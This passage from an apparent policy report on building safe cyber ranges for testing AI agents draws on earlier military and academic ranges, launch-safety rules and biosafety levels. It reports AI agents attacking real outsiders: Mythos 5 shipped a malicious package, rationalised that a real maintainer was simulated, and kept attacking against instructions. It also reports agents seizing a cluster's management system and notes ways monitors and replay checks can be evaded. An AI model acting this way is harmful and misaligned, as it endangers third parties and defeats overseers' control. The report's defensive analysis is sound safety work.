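When the record of a long task outgrows what the model can read at once, the agent software replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information. These suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated results or asked it about the maintainer.

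After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run observed, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Missing information can't explain the attacks, since the model could draw the right conclusion when asked.

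Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often invalid. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding tool, but a human who used such a tool would have the same file. It also noticed that a machine in the range regularly looked up GitHub's address, and took this as a sign that the testers had staged the project. The researchers defined 15 types of clearly invalid justification. All the examples they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 produced more of them than any other model tested. The researchers call this motivated reasoning because it favours whichever conclusion lets the model finish its task.

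Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had milder versions of the problem. They also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Opus 5.5 did not attack. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

In the 100 new scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The figures were 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four models. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. Its 60% therefore depends partly on how difficult the simulator made such steps, and might have been higher if sign-ups had been easier.

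In its own investigation, Anthropic also found Mythos 5 to be an outlier for biased reasoning. It could not identify a single cause in the model's training, but it found that the bias had decreased across its production models over time. Both investigations rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. The contrast between the model's answers and its actions is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons being accurate.

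### Whether a better simulation makes the error more likely

In principle it should, even for an agent that reasons well. Suppose an agent starts with a 90% belief that any website it meets during a test is staged. If the imitations are crude, perhaps only one in 20 would pass for real, whereas a real site always would. After looking closely at a site that seems real, the agent should lower its belief that the site is staged to

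(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.31

If every imitation is perfect, the agent can't learn whether a site is real by inspecting it, and should remain 90% confident that it is fake. Better imitations therefore make the agent more confident that a real site is fake. Training could strengthen this effect, because a model that has encountered thousands of convincing fakes has good reason to expect another.

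Mythos 5 made a different kind of mistake. It attacked whether or not the evidence suggested that the maintainer was real, so more realistic surroundings would probably have changed its behaviour little. But they would have given it more plausible justifications, making it harder for a person reading the transcript to tell whether its inferences were sound or just convenient. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

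An agent has less need to guess what is simulated if the testers give it a complete list of the machines and people in the exercise and tell it to treat everything else as real. This doesn't weaken a test of skill, because human penetration testers work from such a list too. But the list must be accurate. Anthropic mistakenly told its models that they were offline, which gave them a reason to think that a real company was part of the simulation.

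The 3 attacks in 25 runs suggest that an instruction would reduce the problem but not remove it. The instruction in those runs was in a summary, though, and a model might give more weight to one in its original task. A realistic range would still need a barrier that works when the agent is wrong about where it is, so that an agent that mistakes a real person for a simulation can't reach them.

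## What earlier cyber ranges did and how they were kept safe

Engineers built closed networks for dangerous software long before anyone needed one for an AI agent. DETER, a university testbed for live malware, dates from 2003, and the US military's National Cyber Range from about 2012. Their operators had to keep users apart on shared machines, clean up after malware and decide how much outside contact a test needed to be useful. Operators of a shared AI testing range would have to do the same. But the attackers on the older ranges were mostly people, or programs that could do only what someone had programmed them to do.

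### The National Cyber Range

DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed the National Cyber Range between 2009 and 2012. Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures* (2010) likened it to Bikini Atoll, where the United States tested atomic weapons. *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012) reported that DARPA handed the range to the Test Resource Management Center, a Pentagon office, in October 2012. A 2016 presentation by Christensen places the machines at a site in Orlando, Florida, belonging to the contractor Lockheed Martin.

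The National Cyber Range was used by the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other government bodies. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range* describes how a test ran. Staff met the user to agree a specification, set a date, and built the network from a shared pool of machines. The staff could imitate up to 40,000 nodes, including a stand-in for the public internet with its own web and email servers. When the network was ready, the range went "hot" and the test began. Afterwards the staff wrote a report and wiped everything the test had used.

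The range could run four separate tests at once, each at a different classification level, up to Top Secret and the more restricted material above it. Computers that have held secret files generally can't go back to less secret work, but this range's computers could because the staff restored each one to a known clean state between events. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredited the site, and presumably had to be sure that nothing from a secret test would remain for a later user with a lower clearance. An AI range might face the same problem with rival companies that use it one after another.

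*A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* describes control software for a National Cyber Range testbed that managed all the equipment, ran many experiments at once and kept each one isolated. This design is convenient, but anyone who takes over the software also controls the separation between users. It looks riskier now than it did then, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents took over the system that managed a whole research cluster. A similar takeover on a shared range could expose every developer's test.

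Users could also plug in their own equipment as a "black box" without the range having to repeat its security accreditation. That might suit an AI developer that doesn't want to hand over its weights. The developer could bring a locked rack with the model inside, connect it behind the air gap for the test, and take it away afterwards. But the operator would have to accept a machine it couldn't inspect, and the testers would lose the white-box access needed for testing the most dangerous models.

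The center said that using the range cost a fraction of building and running a similar one, but gave no figure. The range has since grown into a network of several sites. The Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* lists testing, training and mission rehearsal among the range's purposes. An AI range would probably face the same pressure to share its time, since a realistic target network is also useful for training human defenders.

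### DETER and the two-constraint method

DETER was far more open. According to its slides, it had a "very lightweight approval process" for academic, industrial and government researchers from almost anywhere in the world, and about 440 ordinary computers. The University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley housed most of the machines, and the National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security funded DETER. Its team later worked on the National Cyber Range, according to the Information Sciences Institute's *ISI to Help Build DARPA National Cyber Range*.

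An operator that admits nearly anyone can't rely on vetting its users, so it has to control what they run. Operators usually did this by isolating every experiment completely. Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues (2008), in *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, thought the drawbacks outweighed the protection. An isolated experiment is hard to set up, observe and control, and an overlooked path or failed device can still break the isolation. Complete isolation also rules out experiments that need some outside contact.

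Their alternative starts from a simple observation. If the testbed knows nothing about an experiment, it has to block everything. If the experiment is already limited in some known way, the testbed can allow more, because it only has to deal with the risks that remain. In practice the method goes as follows:

1. The experimenter states what the experiment must do to give a valid result, including anything dangerous.
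2. The experimenter accepts limits on the experiment that would not spoil that result.
3. The operator adds limits on the testbed, chosen so that the two sets together meet the safety goals.
4. Software monitors both sets for as long as the experiment exists. If the experiment breaks one of its limits, the response ranges from an email to shutting the experiment down. If one of the testbed's own limits fails, the testbed stops.

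The worked example is a study of the spread of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The experimenter writes the worm so that it destroys itself unless it receives a heartbeat signal every 30 seconds. A computer inside the testbed sends the heartbeat, and the testbed blocks the signal from leaving. Neither limit would give much protection alone, but together they mean that a copy of the worm that gets out soon destroys itself.

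Wroclawski and colleagues point out that a fast worm can spread widely in 30 seconds. The flaw may be worse than they suggest, because if each new copy starts its own 30-second countdown and reproduces before the countdown ends, the worm never dies out. They propose also limiting each copy to one message after each heartbeat. A copy outside the testbed receives no heartbeat and so sends nothing, which means the worm can spread only one generation beyond the boundary.

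One generation of the worm can still reach many computers. If 100 infected machines inside the testbed each send one message outside 120 times an hour, once after every heartbeat, up to 100 × 120 = 12,000 outside computers could receive the worm in an hour, unless the testbed also filters that traffic.

The new limit also changes what the experiment can measure. Slow messages matter little to a researcher studying how the worm picks its next target, but they make measurements of how fast it spreads useless. A researcher measuring speed could instead confine the worm to a small set of addresses that internet routers won't forward traffic to. This doesn't slow the worm, but it prevents any large study of how it picks targets. Because the limits are explicit, each researcher can work out their effects before the run.

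All of this depends on the experiment obeying its limits. Wroclawski and colleagues give four reasons an operator might believe it does. They were writing about malware, and some of their reasons apply poorly to an AI agent.

| Ground for trusting the limit | Malware experiment | Nearest equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The experimenter understands the program or has watched it run | The prompt tells the agent to stay in scope, and earlier models did |
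| Construction | A tool generates the code with the limit built in | None for a trained model |
| Verification | A person or a program checks the code | None yet, since nobody can read such a limit from the weights |
| Enforcement | A wrapper or emulator restricts what the code can do | The sandbox or control program blocks the command |

They call belief a very weak basis, acceptable alone only when the risk is very low, though monitoring makes it more acceptable. AISI's July evaluation relied on belief alone for everything its agents did on the open internet. Enforcement is therefore the only solid basis for a capable agent. The operator would normally do the enforcing, so the method loses most of the division of labour that made it attractive.

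The heartbeat remains more effective. When the model runs outside the sandbox, as in AISI's design, the agent can't take another step until the control program passes on the model's next command, so cutting that link stops the agent wherever its commands have been running. It doesn't stop programs the agent has already left on someone else's machine. Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, needed no further instructions once it was in the public registry.

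DETER's first list of testbed limits included a separate virtual network for each experiment, filters on the shared switches, and the routing of any outside traffic through a few machines that inspected and recorded it. The list didn't include wiping machines between experiments, although Wroclawski and colleagues name malware left on a machine as a risk to the next user and mention that some testbeds scrub their disks before and after every experiment. The system they described was still under development, so the paper is better evidence for the reasoning behind the method than for how well it worked.

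### The Cyber Grand Challenge

The nearest forerunner of an AI test was a DARPA contest held in a Las Vegas hotel on 4 August 2016, in which seven programs attacked one another on an isolated network while their developers watched. Each program had to find flaws in unfamiliar software, repair its own copies and break into its rivals' copies. Communications of the ACM put DARPA's budget at $55 million. More than 100 teams had entered, and the top three shared $3.75 million in prizes. Staff of the Naval Postgraduate School and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, neither of which had a team in the final, helped to design and run the contest.

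DARPA's *CFE Event Plan* (2016) says the competition's air gap was there to enforce autonomy by keeping human help out. An AI range would use a gap to keep the programs in, but the same procedure would serve either purpose. Officials had to remove every wireless device and disconnect every cable that crossed the wall. Once they had certified the gap, no cables or digital media could go in, and only referees and appointed officials could enter, after a security sweep. A robot moved data out across the gap on discs.

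DARPA's *CFE Event Log* (2016) shows how untidy isolation became within a few days. The backup robot failed before the start. During play, a referee exported data on a USB drive, which a cadet caught. About a day after the contest ended, a staff member still checking the scores noticed that an audiovisual crew had put a power box just inside the wall and run its cables out between two glass panels. The programme manager let it stay. By then the breach could hardly have affected the result, but the referees had not noticed when the crew opened the wall. A permanent site would have fewer stage crews, but it would still need electricians, who could cause similar breaches.

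The target software also gave some protection. The programs attacked services running on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA had made for the contest, with only seven system calls (requests a program can make to the operating system). An exploit that escaped would have worked on hardly any computers outside the contest. An AI range can't use this precaution, because it has to test whether an agent can break into real systems.

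The organisers of the Cyber Grand Challenge also assumed that competitors might attack the contest itself. Thompson and Vidas (2018) built a system to check submitted software for attempts to subvert the infrastructure, which the rules prohibited. According to Intel's *Simics Software Automates Cyber Grand Challenge Validation*, the system reran each submission on simulated hardware, separate from the machines that produced the scores, and looked for signs of tampering with the operating system. An AI range could similarly replay an agent's commands on a disposable copy of the network.

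Such a replay works only if the copy behaves like the original. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes a decoy that one team put into most of its repaired programs. The decoy looked like an easy flaw on the computers that rivals would normally use for analysis, but no attack could reach it on the contest's own hardware. Several opponents wasted attacks on it. An agent that could recognise a replay might hide its tampering in a similar way.

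Thompson's *Reverse Engineering in Reverse* reports that the checking system also revealed that half of the successful exploits did not work as the developers of the deliberately vulnerable software had intended. The developers had written small programs and planted the flaws themselves, yet had missed others. A testing range contains far more code than those programs, so its builders should expect it to have flaws they don't know about.

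Price and colleagues tried to anticipate how teams would game the scoring, but several teams still found ways. One team's exploits went into an endless loop after scoring, to slow the victim's other services. Teams could also make room for generic defences by removing padding that the organisers had added to the target programs. The organisers kept the performance measures vague to discourage gaming, but later regretted it because some teams guessed wrong about what counted. OpenAI's agents seem to have made a similar mistake ten years later, when they tried to get round a check on their methods that apparently did not exist. Telling an agent exactly how the scorer works might remove one motive for attacking it, though it would make some kinds of cheating easier.

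The programs in the contest showed modest skill, proving only 20 of the 82 sets of target software vulnerable. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human teams and finished last of 15. According to the US Department of Defense, Mike Walker, who managed the programme, said that the prototypes worked only on a very simple research system and that real bugs were more complex. The organisers could therefore plan their precautions for programs much weaker than a good human hacker, which nobody running an agent on Zero Energy can do.

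### A mock town and a multinational exercise

Most of these ranges simulated everything in software. The FBI's range in Huntsville, Alabama, which opened in 2025, also uses real objects. TechSpot's *The FBI built a fake town in Alabama* (2026) describes a site of about 22,000 square feet with a hospital, a gas station and several furnished homes, all wired together. More than 200 servers run the simulations and host malware. FBI investigators and trainees use the site, and none of its systems connects to the outside world.

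Real equipment, such as a car's entertainment system or a hospital device, makes a target more realistic because it includes faults that a designer wouldn't think to imitate. But repeated tests are harder to run on it. AISI can clone a virtual company and let a dozen agents attack their own copies at the same time, while a single physical hospital allows only one attempt at a time. Between attempts, staff would have to restore every device, including any whose built-in software the agent had changed. An AI range might do better to keep a small room of physical equipment for the last step of an attack on industrial machinery, and leave the rest virtual.

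Locked Shields, an annual exercise in which teams defend networks against live attacks, shows that many countries are willing to share a range. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn has organised it since 2010, with Estonia as host nation. SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations, up from four nations in the first edition. They formed 16 multinational teams, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Swedish-French team on the podium at Locked Shields* (2026).

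Locked Shields participants don't all travel to Tallinn; one team worked from Lillehammer, Norway, in 2026. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) notes that the exercise moved to a cloud-based infrastructure in 2025. A range that teams connect to from abroad can't be fully air-gapped, so its organisers have to control who connects and what they can reach. Another NATO exercise, Cyber Coalition, has a similar arrangement. *NATO practises collective cyber defence during Cyber Coalition 2025* (Fiorenza, 2025) reports that about 200 of its more than 1,300 participants were in Tallinn, at the Estonian range CR14, which NATO has accredited for material up to NATO Secret.

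This is good evidence that governments can agree on a host, a timetable and common rules, but weaker evidence that they would share a site for testing AI models. At Locked Shields the teams defend simulated power grids and military systems, so a participating country doesn't have to expose its real ones. A developer or government testing an unreleased model at a shared range would have to bring the actual model.

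### What an AI range could copy

Scheduling is the easiest practice to adopt from earlier ranges. At DETER, a committee reviewed each request, and machines were then booked first come, first served. Terry Benzel, who helped direct DETER, said in *Students Get Hands-On Experience with Open Testbed for Cybersecurity Research* (Campus Technology, 2014) that if ten instructors all wanted a huge project in the week before Thanksgiving, "we've got a problem." Newcomers also tended to reserve far more machines than they used. AI developers' requests would cluster too, because a company that sees a rival preparing a release has a reason to hurry its own. If a range had two bays and each test took four weeks, and four developers asked for the same month, two would start a month late.

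The National Cyber Range's practice of agreeing the specification before setting a date fits an AI range better. Staff need to know what target to build, and they can challenge an inflated request before it takes up a slot. However, developers would have to start talking to the range well before a model is ready.

Wiping would also help an AI range, because restoring every machine to a clean state removes the notes, stolen credentials and hidden programs that an agent has left behind. But it can't remove anything from the model or stop a developer from training its next one on the transcripts. The National Cyber Range let each user own its test data and released the data to others only with that user's approval. An AI range would need to attach conditions to that ownership, including at least a ban on using the transcripts for training.

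That ownership rule creates another problem if the developer is the user. A weapons programme has good reason to want to learn about flaws in its own system, and the Pentagon is the customer in any case, but a company about to sell a model may prefer that nobody else sees the result. The range could avoid this by treating the government institute that ordered the test as the user and the developer as a supplier.

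The National Cyber Range also kept tests at different classification levels separate on one site. An AI range could do the same for companies by treating each one's work as a separate level. Companies would have less reason than military users to trust this separation, because they compete with one another and share no chain of command.

The Cyber Grand Challenge shows why the operator should be someone other than the user. Partway through the final, ForAllSecure asked for a full reboot because its program, Mayhem, seemed to have stopped submitting exploits. The referees paused play, tested their own systems and found no fault. Mayhem was submitting exploits, but for software that was no longer in the contest. The event plan did not allow restarts, and the programme manager would make an exception only if every team agreed. The teams voted against it, and Mayhem still won.

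If ForAllSecure had been running the machines, it would probably have restarted its program, and nobody would have known what the program could achieve without help. A developer testing its own model has many chances to intervene in this way. But the vote was an odd way to decide, since the other teams stood to gain from a refusal. An independent operator needs the authority to refuse such a request itself.

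### Subjects that search for a way out

The safety of older ranges depended partly on who or what was attacking. Professional human attackers usually keep to the agreed targets, knowing that straying could end their careers or lead to prosecution. A worm tries only the methods in its code, so an engineer who reads the code can block them. Neither safeguard applies to an AI agent, which can look for methods nobody gave it and is not deterred by the threat of losing a job or a clearance.

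The Cyber Grand Challenge was the closest precedent, because its programs searched for unknown flaws. But they acted through an interface that accepted only exploits, repaired software and simple network filters, and that limited how many attacks they could launch in each round. An agent with a command line can try almost anything a computer user can. People had also devised the contest's worst surprises, such as the endless loop and the decoy, beforehand, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out their route during the runs.

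An operator can't show that an AI range is safe by releasing old malware on it and finding that nothing escapes. A better test is to have the strongest available model attack the range, as OpenAI did with its own rebuilt environment.

Wroclawski and colleagues' reasoning implies stricter limits for agents than for worms. They let a testbed relax its limits when it has reliable knowledge about the experiment, but a tester who removes a model's safeguards to find out what it can do has very little such knowledge. Under their rule, a testbed that can assume nothing about the experiment must constrain it completely, which is the expensive isolation they had hoped to avoid.

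## Deciding which tests may run, and stopping them

Even on a completely isolated range, someone has to decide whether a test is worth running and when to stop it. Rocket ranges and high-containment laboratories have made these decisions under written rules for decades. Many of those rules would suit AI tests, but the best-known one, a numerical limit on casualties, would not.

### How launch ranges limit casualties

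Before a rocket flies, its operator has to estimate how many members of the public the flight will hurt on average. For each way the flight could fail, analysts multiply the chance of the failure by the area it would affect and by the number of people per unit of that area. They then add up the results:

expected casualties = sum of (chance of failure × area affected × people per unit of area)

The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists separate analyses for the probability of failure, the debris and the exposed population.

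Suppose a rocket has a 2% chance of breaking up over an almost empty coast, where debris would endanger 0.001 square kilometres with 2 people per square kilometre. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of veering into a town, where it would endanger 0.01 square kilometres with 500 people per square kilometre. The total is

(0.02 × 0.001 × 2) + (0.00001 × 0.01 × 500) = 0.00004 + 0.00005 = 0.00009

Veering into the town is 2,000 times less likely than breaking up over the coast, yet it adds more to the total.

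The US limit is 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, or 1 in 10,000, so this flight is just inside it. According to eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, the online federal rules, this limit applies to the total risk to the public, excluding people in aircraft and workers at neighbouring sites, who have separate limits. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million. Without this second limit, an operator could expose one fisherman to the entire 1 in 10,000 risk.

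These numbers are policy choices. An earlier rule in the Code of Federal Regulations limited expected casualties from debris to 0.00003 and set separate limits for other hazards. A later version, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 417.107*, put debris, toxic gas and blast under a single limit of 0.0001. A launch whose only danger was debris could then pose more than three times as much risk as before.

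A rare disaster can also have the same average as a more likely small accident. A 1 in 10 million chance of hurting 1,000 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one both give 0.0001. Operators therefore have to consider how many people each foreseeable failure would hurt on average if it happened, however unlikely it is. If that number is above 0.001, they need either a way to abort the flight or a vehicle with a proven record. Veering into the invented town would hurt 0.01 × 500 = 5 people, so that launch needs one of these even though it meets the overall limit. *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), guidance from the FAA, which licenses commercial launches, describes a way to show compliance.

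At US military launch ranges, the officer who can destroy a rocket in flight works for the range, and the rocket's owner can't overrule the officer. Under the rules for licensed commercial launches, the operator instead names its own safety official, who may examine everything and takes concerns directly to the mission director. The director must address every concern but makes the final decision to launch. Once the rocket is in the air, the flight safety system, often an onboard computer, must abort the flight if the rocket crosses a limit written beforehand.

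### Biosafety levels

Laboratories rely less on calculation. American ones follow four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health define in a joint manual. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and staff can work at an open bench. Level 2, for microbes that cause moderate disease, restricts access and requires enclosed cabinets for work that might produce a spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, such as tuberculosis, and requires two sets of doors and air that flows inwards. At level 4, for Ebola and similar viruses, staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle the viruses inside sealed cabinets.

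The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the microbe. A laboratory can do some diagnostic work on a tuberculosis patient's sample at level 2, but it needs level 3 to grow the bacteria, because a culture contains far more of them than the sample did.

### What carries over to AI

The launch limit works because operators have long records of how rockets fail. Federal rules require their analysis to be statistically valid and at least as cautious as the evidence from past mishaps. Nobody could meet that standard for an AI agent today. In AISI's July test, Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one run in five, while in Anthropic's records, models broke into real systems in about one run in 23,500. These rates differ almost 5,000-fold because the models, tasks and networks were different. A tester has no good way to choose a figure between them for the next model. Barnett and Thiergart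 note that capability tests support statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set, and the same is probably true of predictions about escapes.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs would end in an escape, a range's operators would need about 30,000 independent runs without one. They would have to start again with each new model.

The area and population at risk from an agent are no easier to estimate. Physics determines where debris falls and a census shows who lives there, but an agent with a network connection can reach a hospital on another continent as easily as the building next door. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had instructed its agents to target Hugging Face, so a list of endangered organisations drawn up before the test might well have left it out. The harm can also grow after the run ends, as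 it could have if the registry had not removed Mythos 5's malicious package.

The launch rule about foreseeable failures is more useful here because it doesn't depend on how likely a failure is. Testers can assume that every barrier has failed and ask what the agent could do then. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities similarly, by whether an unchecked release would cause significant harm beyond the site, across the site or only near the source. The answer for an agent will be rough, but it should be good enough to sort tests into a few hazard tiers, each with its own required precautions.

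Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an official scale of AI hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published on 17 November 2026, as Targeted News Service reported. He wants NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to define the levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and is modelled on the Energy Department's nuclear categories and the CDC's biosafety levels. The agencies would check the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

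The framework doesn't contain any levels yet, so a range that opened soon would have to write its own. Kelly would also grade models, but a range needs to grade tests, because the risk depends on the task. The same model can be harmless when it answers a quiz about computer security and dangerous when its safeguards are off and it attacks a network. Growing tuberculosis likewise needs more protection than examining a sample.

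A range could start with four tiers:

| Tier | Typical test | If every barrier failed | Minimum precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiz questions, or exercises with published solutions | Little beyond what public models can already do | Ordinary sandbox |
| 2 | Attack on a simulated network by a model no stronger than public ones | Break-ins at poorly defended organisations | Default-deny network and live monitoring |
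| 3 | Safeguards-off attack by a model stronger than any public one | Break-ins at well-defended organisations | Air gap, approval from outside the team, an operator always on duty |
| 4 | Training that strengthens the capability, or self-replication with the model's own weights | A more dangerous model, or copies of one, at large after the test | As tier 3, with refusal as the default |

Tiers are harder to assign to these tests than biosafety levels are to microbes, because biologists usually know which microbe they are handling, while an evaluator runs the test to find out how dangerous the model is. The range therefore has to guess the tier, and it should guess high. It can start from the best result of the developer's previous model, assume the new model is somewhat more capable, and move the test down a tier only if evidence supports it.

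### Preparing an attack on a simulated power company

To see how a range could turn these ideas into a procedure, suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could black out a regional power company. A government institute agrees to test a helpful-only version with the misuse filters off. The test uses a simulated company with an office network, a control room and the software that opens and closes switches in its substations.

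The staff begin with a threat model, which lists how the agent could misuse each thing they give it. *Securing AI testing environments*, the Australian guidance, includes this among its four key actions. The agent will get an account on one office computer, a command line and a local library of tools. When the staff check what the agent could reach through each of these, they notice that the range's management software can restart every machine on the site, so they move it to a network that the agent's machines can't reach. They also notice that the substation software is a real product, so an attack that works on it in the simulation would also work on real power companies. They give the invented company a web address ending in ".test", which internet engineers have reserved for testing, so that no real company can have the same address. In Irregular's tests, an agent found a real company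 at the invented company's address.

Next they assign a hazard tier. The developer's previous model could already break into hardened office networks, and the new one might find unknown flaws in power grid equipment. That puts the test in tier 3, which requires an air gap.

The team then has to show that a safer test would not answer the question. It doesn't need to test the office network again, because the previous model's results settle that part. It could replace the real substation software with an invented product containing planted flaws, so that any attack the agent developed would be useless elsewhere. The staff run this version first, and could reasonably stop there if the model failed repeatedly with a generous budget. The model succeeds, but that doesn't show whether it could defeat the real product, whose makers have spent years removing easy flaws. The team now has a good reason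 to ask for the more dangerous test.

It should also ask for no more runs than it needs. Suppose the developer will restrict access to the model if it can cause a blackout in at least 10% of attempts. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of 29 failures in a row would be 0.9^29, or about 5%, so 29 straight failures would make a rate that high unlikely. A single confirmed success would be enough for the developer to restrict access as a precaution. Running the test 1,000 times would give a more precise rate, but it would also give agents about 34 times as many chances to escape. AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. It is meant to save computing power, but shorter tests also give agents less time to cause harm.

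Someone outside the test team must then approve the plan, because the team has spent months on the simulation and wants to use it, and the developer wants a result before its release date. The approver should have the power to reject the plan, whoever appoints them. A commercial launch operator's safety official lacks that power, but an AI range needs it more because it can't fall back on a numerical limit. The approver reads the threat model, asks what the developer will do with each possible result, and approves up to 29 runs of one version of the model within two weeks.

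Approvals have an expiry date because they can become out of date, as AISI's approval of open internet access did. In the invented case, the developer offers a newer version of the model halfway through the booking. The approver refuses to include it because nobody has considered what it might be able to do.

### Running the test and stopping it

The staff give the agent's machines credentials that last one hour. A run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy would need about 15 renewals. The control program handles these from outside the sandbox, and the agent can't request one. If the agent copies a credential, the copy works for at most an hour, and an operator can revoke it sooner. Some passwords inside the simulated company, by contrast, are years old, because real companies have old passwords and the agent is supposed to find them.

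An operator watches every run, helped by an AI monitor that reads the agent's commands and by alarms on the network. Live monitoring was one of the three changes AISI made before it resumed most of its testing in October. Monitors miss things, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Rocket launch rules suggest when a test run should be stopped. A rocket's safety system must abort the flight if the rocket crosses a limit, if tracking data are so unreliable that it might cross one unnoticed, or if it nears a condition that could disable the abort system. On the AI range, the equivalent triggers would be an attempt to reach any machine outside the simulation, a gap in the logs, and any contact with the systems that control the shutdown.

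Another launch rule aims to stop a flight from adding to the risk once it can no longer achieve anything useful. An AI range should have the same rule for broken tasks. If the simulated substation crashes, the agent is working on a problem it can't solve, which is how several of the summer's incidents began. The operator should end the run and repair the substation.

A machine should apply these triggers, because people are too slow. If the monitor takes 5 minutes to raise an alarm and the operator takes 10 to decide, an agent that issues a command every ten seconds will issue 90 more before the operator decides. On this range the run stops automatically, and the operator needs the approver's consent to restart it. OpenAI's on-call staff had the opposite arrangement in June, when the run continued unless someone decided to stop it. With automatic stops, false alarms will interrupt good runs,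 and if they happen often, staff will want to loosen the triggers, which should also require the approver's consent.

The Australian guidance also tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown. The staff do this the week before the agent's test, using a harmless program in place of the agent and without telling the night operator when the alarm will come. Suppose the shutdown takes 11 minutes because the operator can isolate the simulated network but doesn't have permission to stop the model. The staff then correct the permissions and repeat the drill until the shutdown takes less than a minute.

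The order of the shutdown also matters, so the operator first cuts the link between the model and the sandbox, then isolates the machines and revokes the credentials. Programs the agent started may still be running, so the staff freeze the machines. Freezing them instead of erasing them preserves the evidence and lets someone check what the agent left behind.

### After the run

In the seventh run, the agent scans the server that synchronizes the range's clocks, and the run stops automatically. The server belongs to the range, not the simulation, and the staff had forgotten that every simulated machine could reach it. They give the simulation its own clock server, and the approver lets the test continue. In the twelfth run, the agent shuts down the simulated substations. The staff read the transcript, confirm that the agent used no shortcut, and end the test with 17 approved runs unused.

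The agent used a previously unknown flaw in the substation software. The range's staff now have to report it privately to the manufacturer, with enough detail to repair it. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days before they publish a flaw, but this one may need longer because a power company may be able to update its substations only during planned maintenance. Until the substations are updated, the transcript describes how to black out real towns, so the staff keep it on the isolated network and give the developer a summary that leaves out the method. This is awkward because the developer has paid for the test and will want to study the transcript.

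The last step is an incident report, and the range needs to define "incident" before the test. OpenAI treated its agents' posts on a German wiki as misalignment and not as a security incident, and a range that chose its categories afterwards could exclude almost any event in the same way. In this example, the report covers the scan of the clock server, although nothing left the site. It records what the agent did, which precaution failed, how long the shutdown took and what the staff changed. If the agent had reached an outside system, the range would also have to warn the owner at once, before it fully understood what had happened. OpenAI waited almost a month to notify the agency that runs Australia's Medicare site.

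Launch operators must compare each flight with what they assumed beforehand and resolve any discrepancy before the same vehicle flies again. This is hard to do well. When OpenAI resumed testing in July, for example, its agents were back on the internet a day later. At an AI range, someone other than the people who made a repair should decide whether it is good enough.

This procedure is slower than what most testers do now. Neither AISI's three changes nor the Australian guidance's four key actions include a hazard tier or a veto by someone outside the team. The full procedure would probably waste time for tests in tiers 1 and 2, and staff who had to fill in a threat model for every quiz would soon stop reading the threat models.

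### When a range should refuse

A range should turn down a test if no possible result would change anyone's decision. If the developer in the invented case had already decided to restrict its model, the attack on the power company would have produced little besides a dangerous transcript. A range should also turn down a test at least until it has the precautions the test needs.

Tests that train a model to have the dangerous capability are harder to judge. Suppose the model had failed to black out the power company, and the institute proposed to train it on thousands of simulated attacks to see whether it could learn. Another failure would strengthen the case that the model is safe, but a success would leave the range with a model that could attack power companies. Even if staff deleted it, they would still know how to train another.

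Biologists have argued over the same problem. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017, it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. Supporters said the experiments would reveal which natural viruses to watch for, and opponents said an accident could start a pandemic.

The value of training a model in this way depends on who else could do it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the same training, and it is better to learn the result first. If the weights will stay on well-protected servers, only the developer or a thief could do it. The test would then show what could follow a theft that may never happen, and running it would create a model that a thief would want, so the range should normally refuse to test closed models this way.

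Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes legal limits on the development and use of the most dangerous AI capabilities. Lawmakers would need to specify whether a testing range may create such a capability in order to measure it. Any exemption for testing would have to be narrow, because a developer could describe almost any training run as a test.

### Whether untested models are riskier

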